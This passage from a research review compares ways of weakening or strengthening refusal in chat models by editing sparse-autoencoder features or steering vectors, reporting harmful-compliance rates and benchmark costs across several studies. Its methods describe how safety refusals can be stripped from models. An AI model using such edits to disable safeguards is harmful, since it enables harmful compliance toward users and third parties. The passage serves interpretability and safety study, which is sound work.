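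Whether the edit works can depend on how its features are chosen. To defend models against jailbreaks, Assogba and colleagues compare a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, using only the tokens that both share. They discard any feature that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, because such a change probably reflects the jailbreak's format. They then run a statistical test on each remaining feature and rank those that change consistently. On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out either the token matching or the statistical test gave a clearly worse balance between safety and general ability, and leaving out both made the model safe but nearly useless. Effective defence often required tens to hundreds of features, which they suggest may explain why earlier attempts with only a handful did poorly.

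Researchers can also start from the refusal direction and look for features whose decoder vectors have high cosine similarity to it. This takes little compute because it needs no further runs of the model. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post about Phi-3 Mini, goes further and decomposes a whole steering vector into a sum of SAE features. It reports several abstract refusal features and steers with combinations of them. But a feature with a similar decoder vector may not have a similar effect, because it may be inactive on the prompts that matter or sit in a layer where changing it does little.

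Attribution estimates the effect directly. Measuring a feature's effect exactly would mean changing it, running the model again and seeing how the output changes, which is too slow for every feature. Attribution patching approximates all the effects together from a gradient, which says how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature:

effect of j ≈ (∂m/∂z_j)(z_j,new − z_j)

Here m is a score for the output, such as the probability of a compliant first word minus the probability of "I", which often begins a refusal. If m falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in a feature, lowering the feature from 5 to 1 would raise m by an estimated 0.4. This estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the feature's old and new values. Yeo and colleagues reduce the resulting error by averaging gradients at ten points between those values.

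Relying on one word for the score is a bigger problem, because a refusal takes several words and a model can begin with "I" and still comply. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) instead compute how early activations affect the refusal direction later in the model. They report that the resulting features make sense for the prompt.

A feature's label is not a reliable guide to what the feature does. Assogba and colleagues looked up the labels of the 25 highest-ranked features in their Llama experiment. The top label concerned freedom of speech and assembly, which has some connection with harmful requests, but others were about web links, music artists and health-conscious drinks. Many of the texts behind the music label also referred to danger or harm. Jørgensen and Hansen produced better labels by matching features to the tags that users had put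 on Stack Exchange posts. They found that features with these labels steered Gemma 2 9B towards the labelled topics far better than earlier work had suggested, but they tested topics such as baseball and biology, not refusal.

A fall in refusal does not prove that a feature represents refusal, however researchers chose the feature. As a control, He and colleagues added the decoder vector of a random feature to Qwen3 4B. The refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts, measured by phrase matching, fell from 76% to 1.2%. They interpret this as general disruption. The feature they had selected raised the rate to 93%, which is much better evidence of a specific effect.

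### A comparison of four searches

Yeo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these searches for weakening refusal. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using Gemma Scope for the former and a similar public collection, Llama Scope, for the latter. Their features came from one of four searches:

- similarity to the refusal direction, across all layers
- the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts
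- attribution patching over all features
- a combined search, which takes a shortlist of the most similar features at each layer and ranks it by attribution

They multiplied the selected features by a negative constant and tested the models on 100 harmful requests from each of JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used the HarmBench classifier to score the answers for harmful compliance.

The combined search worked on both models. Similarity alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it favoured features near the layer the refusal direction came from. Selecting features separately at each layer avoids this bias and can include features in other layers that affect refusal later on. Attribution alone did poorly. On Gemma, it often selected features for creativity or programming syntax, presumably because they affect the first word of the answer without affecting refusal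 as a whole. The shortlist removes most of these features. The activation difference also often selected irrelevant features.

The simpler searches generally worked better on Llama than on Gemma. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to SAE design, since Llama Scope uses TopK and Gemma Scope uses learned thresholds. The two SAE collections also differ in size and underlying model, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

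Yeo and colleagues also tested directional ablation and treated it as an upper bound for the feature edits. They assumed this because ablation works so well. A feature edit could in principle remove more refusal, since it can act on directions that the difference between means does not include. This is less likely with their searches, however, because all but the activation-difference search depend on the refusal direction. Even the search that uses attribution alone depends on it. Attribution normally compares each harmful prompt with a harmless one of about the same length, but they replaced the harmless prompt with the harmful one run under directional ablation. Ablation also had an advantage in the comparison because it acted on every layer, while the feature edits acted only on layers with selected features.

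The feature edits look stronger than they would be in ordinary use because Yeo and colleagues selected features separately for each harmful prompt, using the same prompts for selection and evaluation. They did this to learn which search best identifies the causes of a given refusal. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed set of features, chosen in advance, would work on new requests. They also computed the refusal direction on the evaluation prompts, so edits that use that direction have the same problem.

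Evidence is mixed on whether such features carry over to new data. Over 60% of the refusal features that Yeo and colleagues had found on other data reappeared in a later experiment with reworded harmful prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied a different ability in Gemma 2, telling whether a question has an answer, and found that SAE features transferred inconsistently to new datasets.

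### Effects on coherence and reasoning

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the edited models could still write normal text and solve problems. The table shows loss on answers to Alpaca instructions (lower is better) and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Edit | Gemma: loss | GSM8K | ARC | Llama: loss | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
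| None | 0.291 | 62.2 | 73.7 | 0.145 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Directional ablation | 0.337 | 59.8 | 69.4 | 0.150 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Similarity | 0.321 | 57.6 | 72.1 | 0.215 | 84.3 | 77.8 |
| Activation difference | 1.012 | 23.2 | 63.1 | 0.251 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| Attribution | 0.353 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 0.219 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Combined search | 0.310 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 0.224 | 84.2 | 77.6 |

On Gemma, the combined search did less damage than directional ablation on all three tests. The difference on GSM8K is too small to mean much, but loss rose less than half as much, and the ARC score fell by 0.8 points instead of 4.3. The activation-difference search nearly destroyed Gemma's ability to solve math problems, which fits its tendency to select irrelevant features.

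The result was the opposite on Llama, where directional ablation raised loss by only 0.005 and the combined search raised it by 0.079, about 16 times as much. The combined search also had the lowest ARC score of any edit, 4.1 points below the original model. Loss on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, rose by 0.029 after ablation and 0.120 after the combined search. Yeo and colleagues describe their method as comparable to ablation on coherence and as strong on reasoning, except on ARC for Llama. The figures support this much better for Gemma than for Llama.

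They suggest that Llama is more sensitive because it is larger, but two models from different families, with different SAEs, are too few to tell. Multiplying a feature has no effect where the feature is inactive, so loss on harmless text can rise only if some of the selected features are active there. On Llama, the search therefore seems to have selected features that also have other functions, even though refusal features are mostly inactive on harmless prompts.

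### What the dictionary leaves out

A search can only find features that the SAE has learned, which depend partly on its training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), a report of preliminary results, describes an SAE trained on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model, as it processed web text from the Pile. This SAE could not express the refusal direction as a sum of a few interpretable features. Its best refusal feature was too broad and steered the model less well than the refusal direction did. The SAE either lacked the relevant concept or had split it across many features.

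A second SAE, trained on the same model's activations from conversations, yielded better refusal features for steering. This is probably because web text contains few refusals, so an SAE trained on it would reduce its loss very little by learning a feature for them.

Many public SAEs also differ from the chat model because they were trained on the base model, which had not yet been taught to refuse. Earlier work found that such SAEs usually still reconstruct a chat model's activations well. One plausible reason is that chat training mainly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. Yeo and colleagues checked this for Gemma by training the Gemma Scope SAEs further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

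The original and retrained SAEs performed about equally well on the Pile and on harmful prompts, but differed on the model's own answers to everyday instructions. There, replacing activations with reconstructions raised the loss by 42% to 60% with the original SAEs, but only by 7% to 12% with the retrained ones. The retrained SAEs also reproduced the refusal direction more accurately, with a cosine similarity to the actual direction of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the original SAEs. A base-model SAE can therefore seem adequate on general text and still distort the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues expect a search with retrained SAEs to find better features, but they used the original ones in their main comparison.

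A larger dictionary may not solve the problem, because it can split a broad concept into several narrow features, and editing one leaves the others able to produce a refusal. Two SAEs can also divide the same activations differently by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward (MLP) part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more than some older designs. A "refusal feature" therefore depends partly on the SAE it was found in, and another SAE for the same layer may have no close equivalent.

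Standard quality measures don't reliably identify the best SAE dictionary for steering. The usual measures are sparsity, which is the average number of active features, and reconstruction quality, which is often the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. These do not always agree with each other or with the SAE's effect on the model. He et al. found that allowing more active features hardly changed the variation explained, but generally brought the model's performance closer to normal when it ran on the reconstructed activations.

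Assogba and colleagues tested whether an SAE's sparsity or reconstruction quality predicts how well it works for steering. They compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different levels of sparsity, always intervening at the same layer of a given model, and measured the balance between safety and general ability after steering. Neither measure had a consistent relationship with that balance. They conclude that having useful directions at the chosen layer matters more, although they still expect a very poor reconstruction to do harm.

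The form of Assogba and colleagues' edit may explain much of their finding about reconstruction quality. They add a fixed vector to the activation and restore the reconstruction error completely, so a poor reconstruction cannot damage the activation directly. It can affect only which features they select and the directions of the decoder vectors. The finding might not hold for edits that set or multiply a feature, because these depend on the encoder measuring the feature's strength correctly for every token. They were also strengthening resistance to jailbreaks, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison for removing refusal.

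Jørgensen and Hansen reached a similar conclusion about sparsity with a different edit, fixing topic features at chosen values in Gemma 2 9B. SAEs with many active features steered the model about as well as those with few. An earlier study had found that interpretable features were more useful for steering mainly in very sparse SAEs. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, however, they could not steer the model well. Assogba and colleagues did steer that model successfully with an SAE from the same collection, but they chose features differently and used a different edit.

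## What do these edits cost in capability?

For sparse-autoencoder features, the most detailed measurements of lost capability come from an experiment that strengthened refusal. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how much removing refusal reduces capability.

### Clamping one refusal feature upward

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini safer without retraining it. They trained an SAE with about 24,600 features on the model's activations and found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal of one plainly harmful request. They clamped each of these upward in turn, tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard's test set, and kept the feature that most increased refusal of unsafe prompts.

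The main experiment clamped this one feature to a high value on every prompt, harmful or not, and added the reconstruction error back. The table gives percentages for the unedited model and for two clamp strengths. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| | Unedited | Lower clamp | Higher clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unsafe WildGuard prompts | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
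| Refusals, safe WildGuard prompts | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Refusals, safe XSTest prompts | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The last few points of refusal came with by far the largest side effects. Raising the clamp from the lower value to the higher one increased refusal of unsafe prompts by about 5 points, but it also increased refusal of safe WildGuard prompts by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

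O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including subjects unrelated to harm, such as math. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At the higher clamp, the model lost most of its advantage over guessing and chose option C far more often than any other.

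The clamp did make the model harder to attack over several turns. In one test, a second language model tried to lead Phi-3 Mini towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The attack succeeded in 56% of conversations with the unedited model, 43% with the lower clamp and 33% with the higher one. But a system prompt that urged caution lowered the success rate to 29% and left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged. Its main drawback was that the model then refused 55% of the safe XSTest prompts.

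The loss in capability depends heavily on how strongly the features are clamped. O'Brien and colleagues also clamped two refusal features together, at much lower values, to defend against adversarial suffixes. At the mildest setting, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. When they clamped the same two features at the higher strength from the main experiment, GSM8K accuracy fell to 8%.

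They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a newly trained SAE. Refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusal of safe ones from 3% to 12%, while MMLU fell from 68% to 59% and GSM8K from 79% to 61%. Refusal of safe XSTest prompts stayed at 8%, according to the appendix. The main results give 60.65%, which looks like a misprint because it is identical to the GSM8K score. A slightly stronger clamp raised refusal of unsafe prompts by only 2 more points but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 7%.

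### A philosophy feature as a control

These losses could mean that refusal is closely tied to a model's general abilities, or that clamping any feature this hard does damage. To find out which, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy in the same SAE. This sometimes lowered benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did. The model brought philosophy into unrelated answers and made things up, in one case crediting Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers concluded that the losses probably reflect a general limitation of feature steering, not a trade-off between safety and capability.

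The control supports that conclusion, but it is only one feature, from the same SAE and layer of one model. The philosophy feature also affected refusal. When the researchers screened the 52 candidates, clamping this feature cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 30%. Their printed examples suggest that refusals of unsafe prompts fell because the model answered with philosophy instead. Asked how to counterfeit money, it lectured on what money is and why people trust it, which is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

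### What carries over to removing refusal

Clamping a refusal feature to a high value disturbs the model's activations more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. Suppose the feature has the value 0 on a math problem and 5 on a harmful request, and its decoder vector has length one. Clamping the feature at 8 moves the activation by 8 on the math problem but by only 3 on the harmful request. Setting the feature to zero does not change the activation on the math problem. Zeroing the feature would therefore mostly avoid the kind of disturbance that causes the heavy losses on GSM8K and MMLU.

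This argument assumes that the feature is inactive on benchmark questions. O'Brien and colleagues have some evidence on this from an experiment in which they multiplied the refusal feature's activation instead of fixing it at a set value. Multiplying it by 100 left MMLU at 67.7% and GSM8K at 82.4%, both close to normal. Multiplying it by 1,000 reduced MMLU to 0.3% and GSM8K to 18.8%. That MMLU score is far below chance, so the model can hardly have been giving valid answers.

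Multiplying zero has no effect, so the encoder must detect some trace of the feature in benchmark questions, though probably a very weak one. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have multiplied the feature before the SAE discards its weaker features, so the multiplication could have preserved a signal that the SAE would normally discard. Multiplying by 100 adds 99 times the feature's original value, whereas zeroing subtracts that value once. If the larger change barely affects the scores, zeroing should affect them even less, but the researchers did not test this directly.

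Fixing a feature at a negative value could still do similar damage because, like an upward clamp, it moves the activation on every prompt. Editing many features also raises the chance that some are active on ordinary text, as seems to have happened when Yeo and colleagues weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The usable range of contrastive steering

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much contrastive activation addition, a dense steering method, can change a behaviour if the model may lose only a fixed amount of accuracy. Raj tested seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He steered each behaviour up and down, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

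For each combination, Raj first chose a layer by its effect on behaviour, then looked for the strength α with the largest effect that satisfied this condition:

min over k of LCB[ΔA_k(α)] ≥ −ε

Here ΔA_k is the change in accuracy on benchmark k, LCB is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and ε is the permitted loss. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking the model to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. The condition uses the minimum across benchmarks, so even the worst-affected one had to stay within the limit. If no steering strength both helped and met the condition, the model stayed unsteered. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

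| Permitted loss | Combinations steered, of 56 | Passed on new questions | Share of those steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour and keep the drop in accuracy within a set limit. With a 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings changed the behaviour but only 9 stayed within the limit, so nearly all the settings that failed did so on the accuracy requirement. Raj notes that some may have failed because the confidence intervals were cautious, not because the model lost capability. Raising the limit to 3 points made steering possible in almost every setting, and raising it to 5 made little further difference.

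Raj also checked whether the vector's direction caused the changes in behaviour, or whether disturbing the model in general did. Some control vectors were random but had the same length as the real one. Others came from the same examples with the two sides of each pair swapped at random. For a more demanding control, Raj scaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. Across 109 settings, the real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the controls shifted it by close to zero.

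These controls show that an arbitrary edit of the same size doesn't produce the intended behaviour. They didn't measure accuracy, so they don't show whether such an edit would reduce capability as much.

Passing three benchmarks did not rule out damage elsewhere. For the settings chosen at the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, meaning the models predicted the next word less well. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, but this test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

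Raj's most direct evidence about weakening refusal comes from the models' full written answers, which a language model rated for refusal on a scale from 0 to 4. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average rating from 2.62 to 2.25, and adding it also lowered the average slightly, to 2.51. On Llama 3.1 8B, subtraction produced answers that had not ended after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts, and Raj excluded these prompts from the ratings. This subtraction setting had met the 3-point limit on all three multiple-choice benchmarks when Raj selected it.

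### Why capability falls

One explanation is that steering moves activations away from those the model normally produces, so later layers can't process them properly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this mathematically. It assumes that normal activations lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the further steering moves an activation from this surface, the less reliably the rest of the network can use it. Because the paper assumes this relationship, a good fit to the data supports it only weakly.

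Raj found that larger perturbations tended to increase loss on Wikipedia text more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Perturbation size here is how far an edit moves an activation, relative to the activation's usual length. The result is consistent with the idea that perturbation size itself does damage. However, scaling up a vector also scales up any unwanted content in it, so the correlation would appear even if the unwanted content did all the damage.

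Papers also disagree about what makes an activation abnormal. Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction, so some newer methods rotate activations instead, which preserves their length. *Selective Steering* (2026) attributes the collapse into incoherent text to changes in length, and suggests that smaller models tolerate these changes less well. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that holding the length constant can itself damage the text at high steering strengths. When the length was allowed to grow modestly, perplexity fell by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

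A second explanation is entanglement, meaning the refusal vector also contains directions the model needs for other tasks. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, reports that vectors computed from harmful and harmless prompts overlap with directions for writing style, logic and coding. An edit that avoids this overlap disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less. Ordinary ablation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text in all five models tested, by 0.2% to 22%.

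Cristofano measured only a small overlap, however. In one model, the refusal vector had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with the logic direction and 0.18 with the coding direction, and the named directions together explained only about 3.5% of the refusal vector. The preprint has no math or coding results for ordinary ablation, so it supports entanglement as a cause of changes in ordinary text but does not establish that ablation makes a model worse at math or programming.

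In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that even a small part of a CAA vector can have a large effect. They measured how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes of the vector in different directions. The sharpest directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so removing them hardly changed where it pointed. Yet steering along them alone had the opposite of the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases. In a jailbreaking experiment, these directions disrupted control whether the researchers steered towards the behaviour or away from it, which suggests that the directions are noise. These results concern control over behaviour, and we don't yet know whether the same directions cause the losses on knowledge and math.

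Choosing different examples can keep some unwanted content out of a vector. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses only harmful prompts and compares those a model refuses with those it answers, to reduce the share of harmful content in the vector.

The SAE itself could also contribute to the capability losses. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether information lost in reconstruction harms Phi-3 Mini by running the model on unedited reconstructions. MMLU fell only from 68.8% to 66.5%, and GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Lost information therefore cannot explain the collapse under the higher clamp, especially since the researchers added the reconstruction error back when steering. The refusal feature could still combine refusal with other functions. The researchers suggest that a larger SAE might have narrower features and allow more precise steering, but they did not try one, and they do not explain what causes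 the losses.

The philosophy feature is apparently unrelated to refusal but did similar damage, which makes it less likely that refusal is unusually entangled with capability. The damage could still have come from either the size of the push or other content in the feature, because both explanations could apply to the philosophy feature too. A better test would move activations equally far along a refusal vector and along random directions, then compare the drops in score on the same benchmarks. He and colleagues ran a similar control with random features on Qwen3 4B, but its result concerns refusals, not benchmark scores.

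### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering checks each prompt first and steers only if the check calls for it, so it cannot harm the answers to prompts it leaves alone, whatever causes the damage. O'Brien and colleagues used WildGuard to classify each prompt and applied the higher clamp only to those it labelled unsafe. The table compares the percentages with those for constant steering.

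| | Unedited | Always steered | Conditionally steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unsafe WildGuard prompts | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Refusals, safe WildGuard prompts | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

Steering only the prompts that WildGuard labelled unsafe kept almost three quarters of the gain in refusal and avoided nearly all of the loss in capability. The rest of the gain was lost on unsafe prompts that WildGuard labelled safe. WildGuard also judged whether the model's answers to these prompts were refusals, so its mistakes can affect both which prompts are steered and how the answers are scored. An attacker who gets a harmful prompt past the classifier also avoids the steering.

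In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared adding a refusal vector on every prompt with conditional activation steering (CAST), an established method that uses the model's own activations to determine whether to add the vector. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered in usable detail. For each request, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that shared the request's structure or its alarming words.

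Without steering, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts and answered 97% to 99% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results with steering. Changes in MMLU are in percentage points, and the other columns are percentages.

| Model | MMLU change, always | MMLU change, CAST | Harmful refused, always | Harmful refused, CAST | Harmless answered, always | Harmless answered, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
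| Qwen2.5 3B | −20.8 | −3.4 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −21.6 | −1.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −0.1 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −17.2 | −0.5 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 28.4 | 76.8 |

CAST preserved MMLU accuracy far better than constant steering, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts was 7 to 29 percentage points lower. It also caused over-refusal that was hardly visible in the MMLU scores. Llama's MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts it answered was 26 points lower than before steering. Gemma lost half a point on MMLU and 22 points on the harmless prompts. MMLU questions probably seldom trigger the steering because few of them resemble harmful requests, while harmless prompts with wording or structure similar to harmful requests often do.

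AlphaSteer, which learns how strongly to steer each prompt, showed the opposite pattern. It lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 10 points, but Gemma still answered 95% of the harmless prompts. A good result on either test therefore doesn't rule out a large loss on the other. The refusal counts seem fairly reliable. Canesse and colleagues made them with WildGuard, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 answers sampled across models and steering methods.

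All of these experiments used conditional steering to strengthen refusal. The effects of directional ablation and feature zeroing already depend somewhat on the prompt, which helps protect scores on harmless benchmarks. But these edits still act strongly on harmful requests, so a model could keep its full MMLU and GSM8K scores and still give worse answers to the requests it has stopped refusing.

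## Which edit removes more refusal for the same disturbance?

A weak edit nearly always appears to disturb the model little. Suppose one method removes a tenth of a model's refusals without lowering its MMLU accuracy, and another removes half of them but reduces accuracy by five points. We can't tell from these figures which method is better, because the stronger edit might also leave accuracy unchanged if we turned it down until it removed only a tenth. Any comparison of methods at their default strengths has this problem.

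A common argument for editing SAE features is that the effect is localised, meaning that it changes one behaviour and disturbs little else. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examines this by comparing SAE ablation with dense steering at equal strength, measuring how much harmful compliance each edit produces for a given change in the activations.

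### What default strengths hide

The first comparison was an ordinary one on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts that the unedited model had refused. An edit counted as successful on a prompt if the answer was unsafe and coherent. The table gives percentages.

| Edit | Successes | Coherent answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Dense steering at every layer | 31.5 | 100.0 | 62.8 |
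| SAE ablation, medium set of features | 15.2 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| SAE ablation, large set | 21.9 | 100.0 | 67.3 |
| SAE ablation, very large set | 9.0 | 31.0 | 66.3 |
| SAE ablation, large random set | 1.5 | 99.2 | 67.3 |

Judging by MMLU alone, SAE ablation looks better. Ablating the medium and large feature sets left accuracy within a point of normal, while dense steering lowered it by about five points. But dense steering also produced far more successes, so it may have been the stronger edit.

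The very large set's MMLU score is also misleading, because it fell by less than two points even though more than two thirds of the written answers were incoherent. MMLU only requires choosing one of four options, so the score may not reflect a collapse in the model's writing.

### Matching the edits

For a fairer comparison, Luo and colleagues matched the edits in two ways. They compared edits with similar success rates to see which cost more capability, and edits with the same perturbation size to see which produced more successes. For an edit that changes an activation x to x', the perturbation size is:

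‖x' − x‖ / ‖x‖

The researchers used the same refusal direction for both methods so that they could compare the types of edit rather than ways of finding a target. This direction was the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answered. Dense steering shifted activations along this direction, away from refusal, by an adjustable amount. SAE ablation removed the features at one layer whose decoder vectors most closely matched the direction. The results therefore don't rule out that a better search would find more useful features.

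The experiments used Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) and Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For every model except the 27B, the main comparisons used six random splits of the prompts, each with 160 refused prompts not used to build the direction. The total was 960 test prompts per model, plus 3,000 MMLU questions and 600 GSM8K questions.

Llama Guard classified each answer as safe or unsafe. A separate automatic check rejected answers that were too short, repeated themselves, used too few different words or contained too few letters. The researchers then scored the same answers with HarmBench's classifier.

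### On Gemma 2 9B, the baseline decides the winner

Luo and colleagues matched the edits by success rate, which explains why they report a tie, with rates differing by no more than 1.5 points. The benchmark scores are more informative. At the lower of two success rates, SAE ablation scored 0.6 points higher than dense steering on MMLU and 2 points higher on GSM8K. At the higher rate, it scored 2.2 points lower on MMLU and 4.7 points lower on GSM8K.

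When matched by perturbation size, SAE ablation at first seemed better than dense steering. It succeeded more often at every layer, by 9.4 points at a perturbation size of about 0.15, 10.4 points at 0.20 and 6.6 points at 0.30. At the two smaller sizes, it did not measurably reduce capability more than dense steering did. At the largest, it scored 3.4 points lower on MMLU and 9 points lower on GSM8K.

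This comparison is still uneven, because the SAE edit applies its whole perturbation at one layer while the dense edit spreads the same total over all of them. At equal totals, the dense edit's strength coefficient was a third to a half of what a single-layer version would have used. One large perturbation at the right layer may well remove more refusal than many small ones, some of them at layers where refusal is hard to change.

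So the researchers repeated the test with dense steering applied only at the SAE's layer. They also tried a version restricted to the directions available to the SAE edit, steering only along the part of the refusal direction that a weighted sum of the selected features' decoder vectors could express. That part had 68% to 84% of the full direction's length, depending on the number of features. The table gives the success rate according to each judge.

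| Perturbation size | Judge | SAE ablation | Dense, same layer | Dense, restricted to SAE directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Llama Guard | 13.5 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.16 | HarmBench | 13.7 | 16.4 | 14.0 |
| 0.20 | Llama Guard | 16.3 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| 0.20 | HarmBench | 14.9 | 20.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.31 | Llama Guard | 20.9 | 49.6 | 41.4 |
| 0.31 | HarmBench | 14.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |

Both dense versions now beat SAE ablation at every size and with both judges. By Llama Guard's labels, every difference is statistically clear except the one between SAE ablation and the restricted version at the smallest size. At the largest size, same-layer dense steering succeeded more than twice as often as SAE ablation. It also scored 2 points higher on MMLU and about 12 points higher on GSM8K, and every answer passed the coherence check.

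The SAE edit looks even worse under HarmBench's labels. Its success rate stayed between 14% and 15% while the perturbation nearly doubled, so the extra features seem to have added disturbance but almost no harmful compliance. Llama Guard's figures rose, so relying on them alone would have hidden this.

Geometry probably explains part of the gap. Dense steering moves an activation along the refusal direction. A feature's decoder vector usually points only partly that way, so removing the feature also moves the activation in other directions. If a decoder vector has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the refusal direction, removing a feature with a value of 10 moves the activation by 3 along the refusal direction and by about 9.5 at right angles to it. The movement at right angles makes the perturbation larger but need not affect refusal. Removing many such features may cancel some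 of this movement, but not necessarily all.

The ranking of the features fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues compared how strongly each feature responded to harmful prompts that the model refused and to those it answered. They used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The top-ranked features responded more to refused prompts, with an average d of 0.53. The average was 0.13 for the whole medium set and 0.01 for the last features added to the very large set. Those last features hardly distinguish refused from answered prompts, so removing them can do damage with little effect on refusal. Very small sets had too few features, since no single feature controlled refusal.

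The same-layer comparison covers only one layer of one model. When the researchers applied the medium-set SAE edit at other layers, its success rate ranged from 7.5% at the earliest layer they tried to 29.0% at the latest, compared with 17.0% at the layer used in the main comparison. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed close to normal throughout. SAE ablation might therefore do better against dense steering at a later layer, unless dense steering also improves there.

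### Removing random features

Any large disturbance might weaken refusal, so Luo and colleagues also removed a random set of features as large as the selected one. On Gemma 2 9B this produced almost no successes, so the selected features are specifically connected to refusal. In separate benign tests, removing the random set reduced GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%, compared with 66% after removing the selected features. MMLU fell by only about a point, so measuring capability with MMLU alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

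The random-feature control of He and colleagues almost eliminated refusals, but it added a random feature's decoder vector instead of removing features. It therefore doesn't contradict the near absence of successes, and neither kind of control can replace the other.

The random control is also weaker than it looks on Gemma 2 27B, where removing the random features moved activations by only 2% of their length, compared with 27.5% for the selected ones. The lack of successes shows that removing an arbitrary set of features isn't enough to disable refusal, but the control didn't test an arbitrary disturbance as large as the selected edit.

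### The larger leads on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B

At equal perturbation size on Llama 3.1 8B, SAE ablation beat dense steering by 30 to 38 points at every layer. MMLU was about the same under both edits, and the SAE edit's only clear harm was a 6-point drop on GSM8K at the largest size. Strengthening the dense edit hardly helped. At a perturbation size of 0.77, more than double that of any SAE edit in the comparison, it still succeeded on just 5.7% of prompts.

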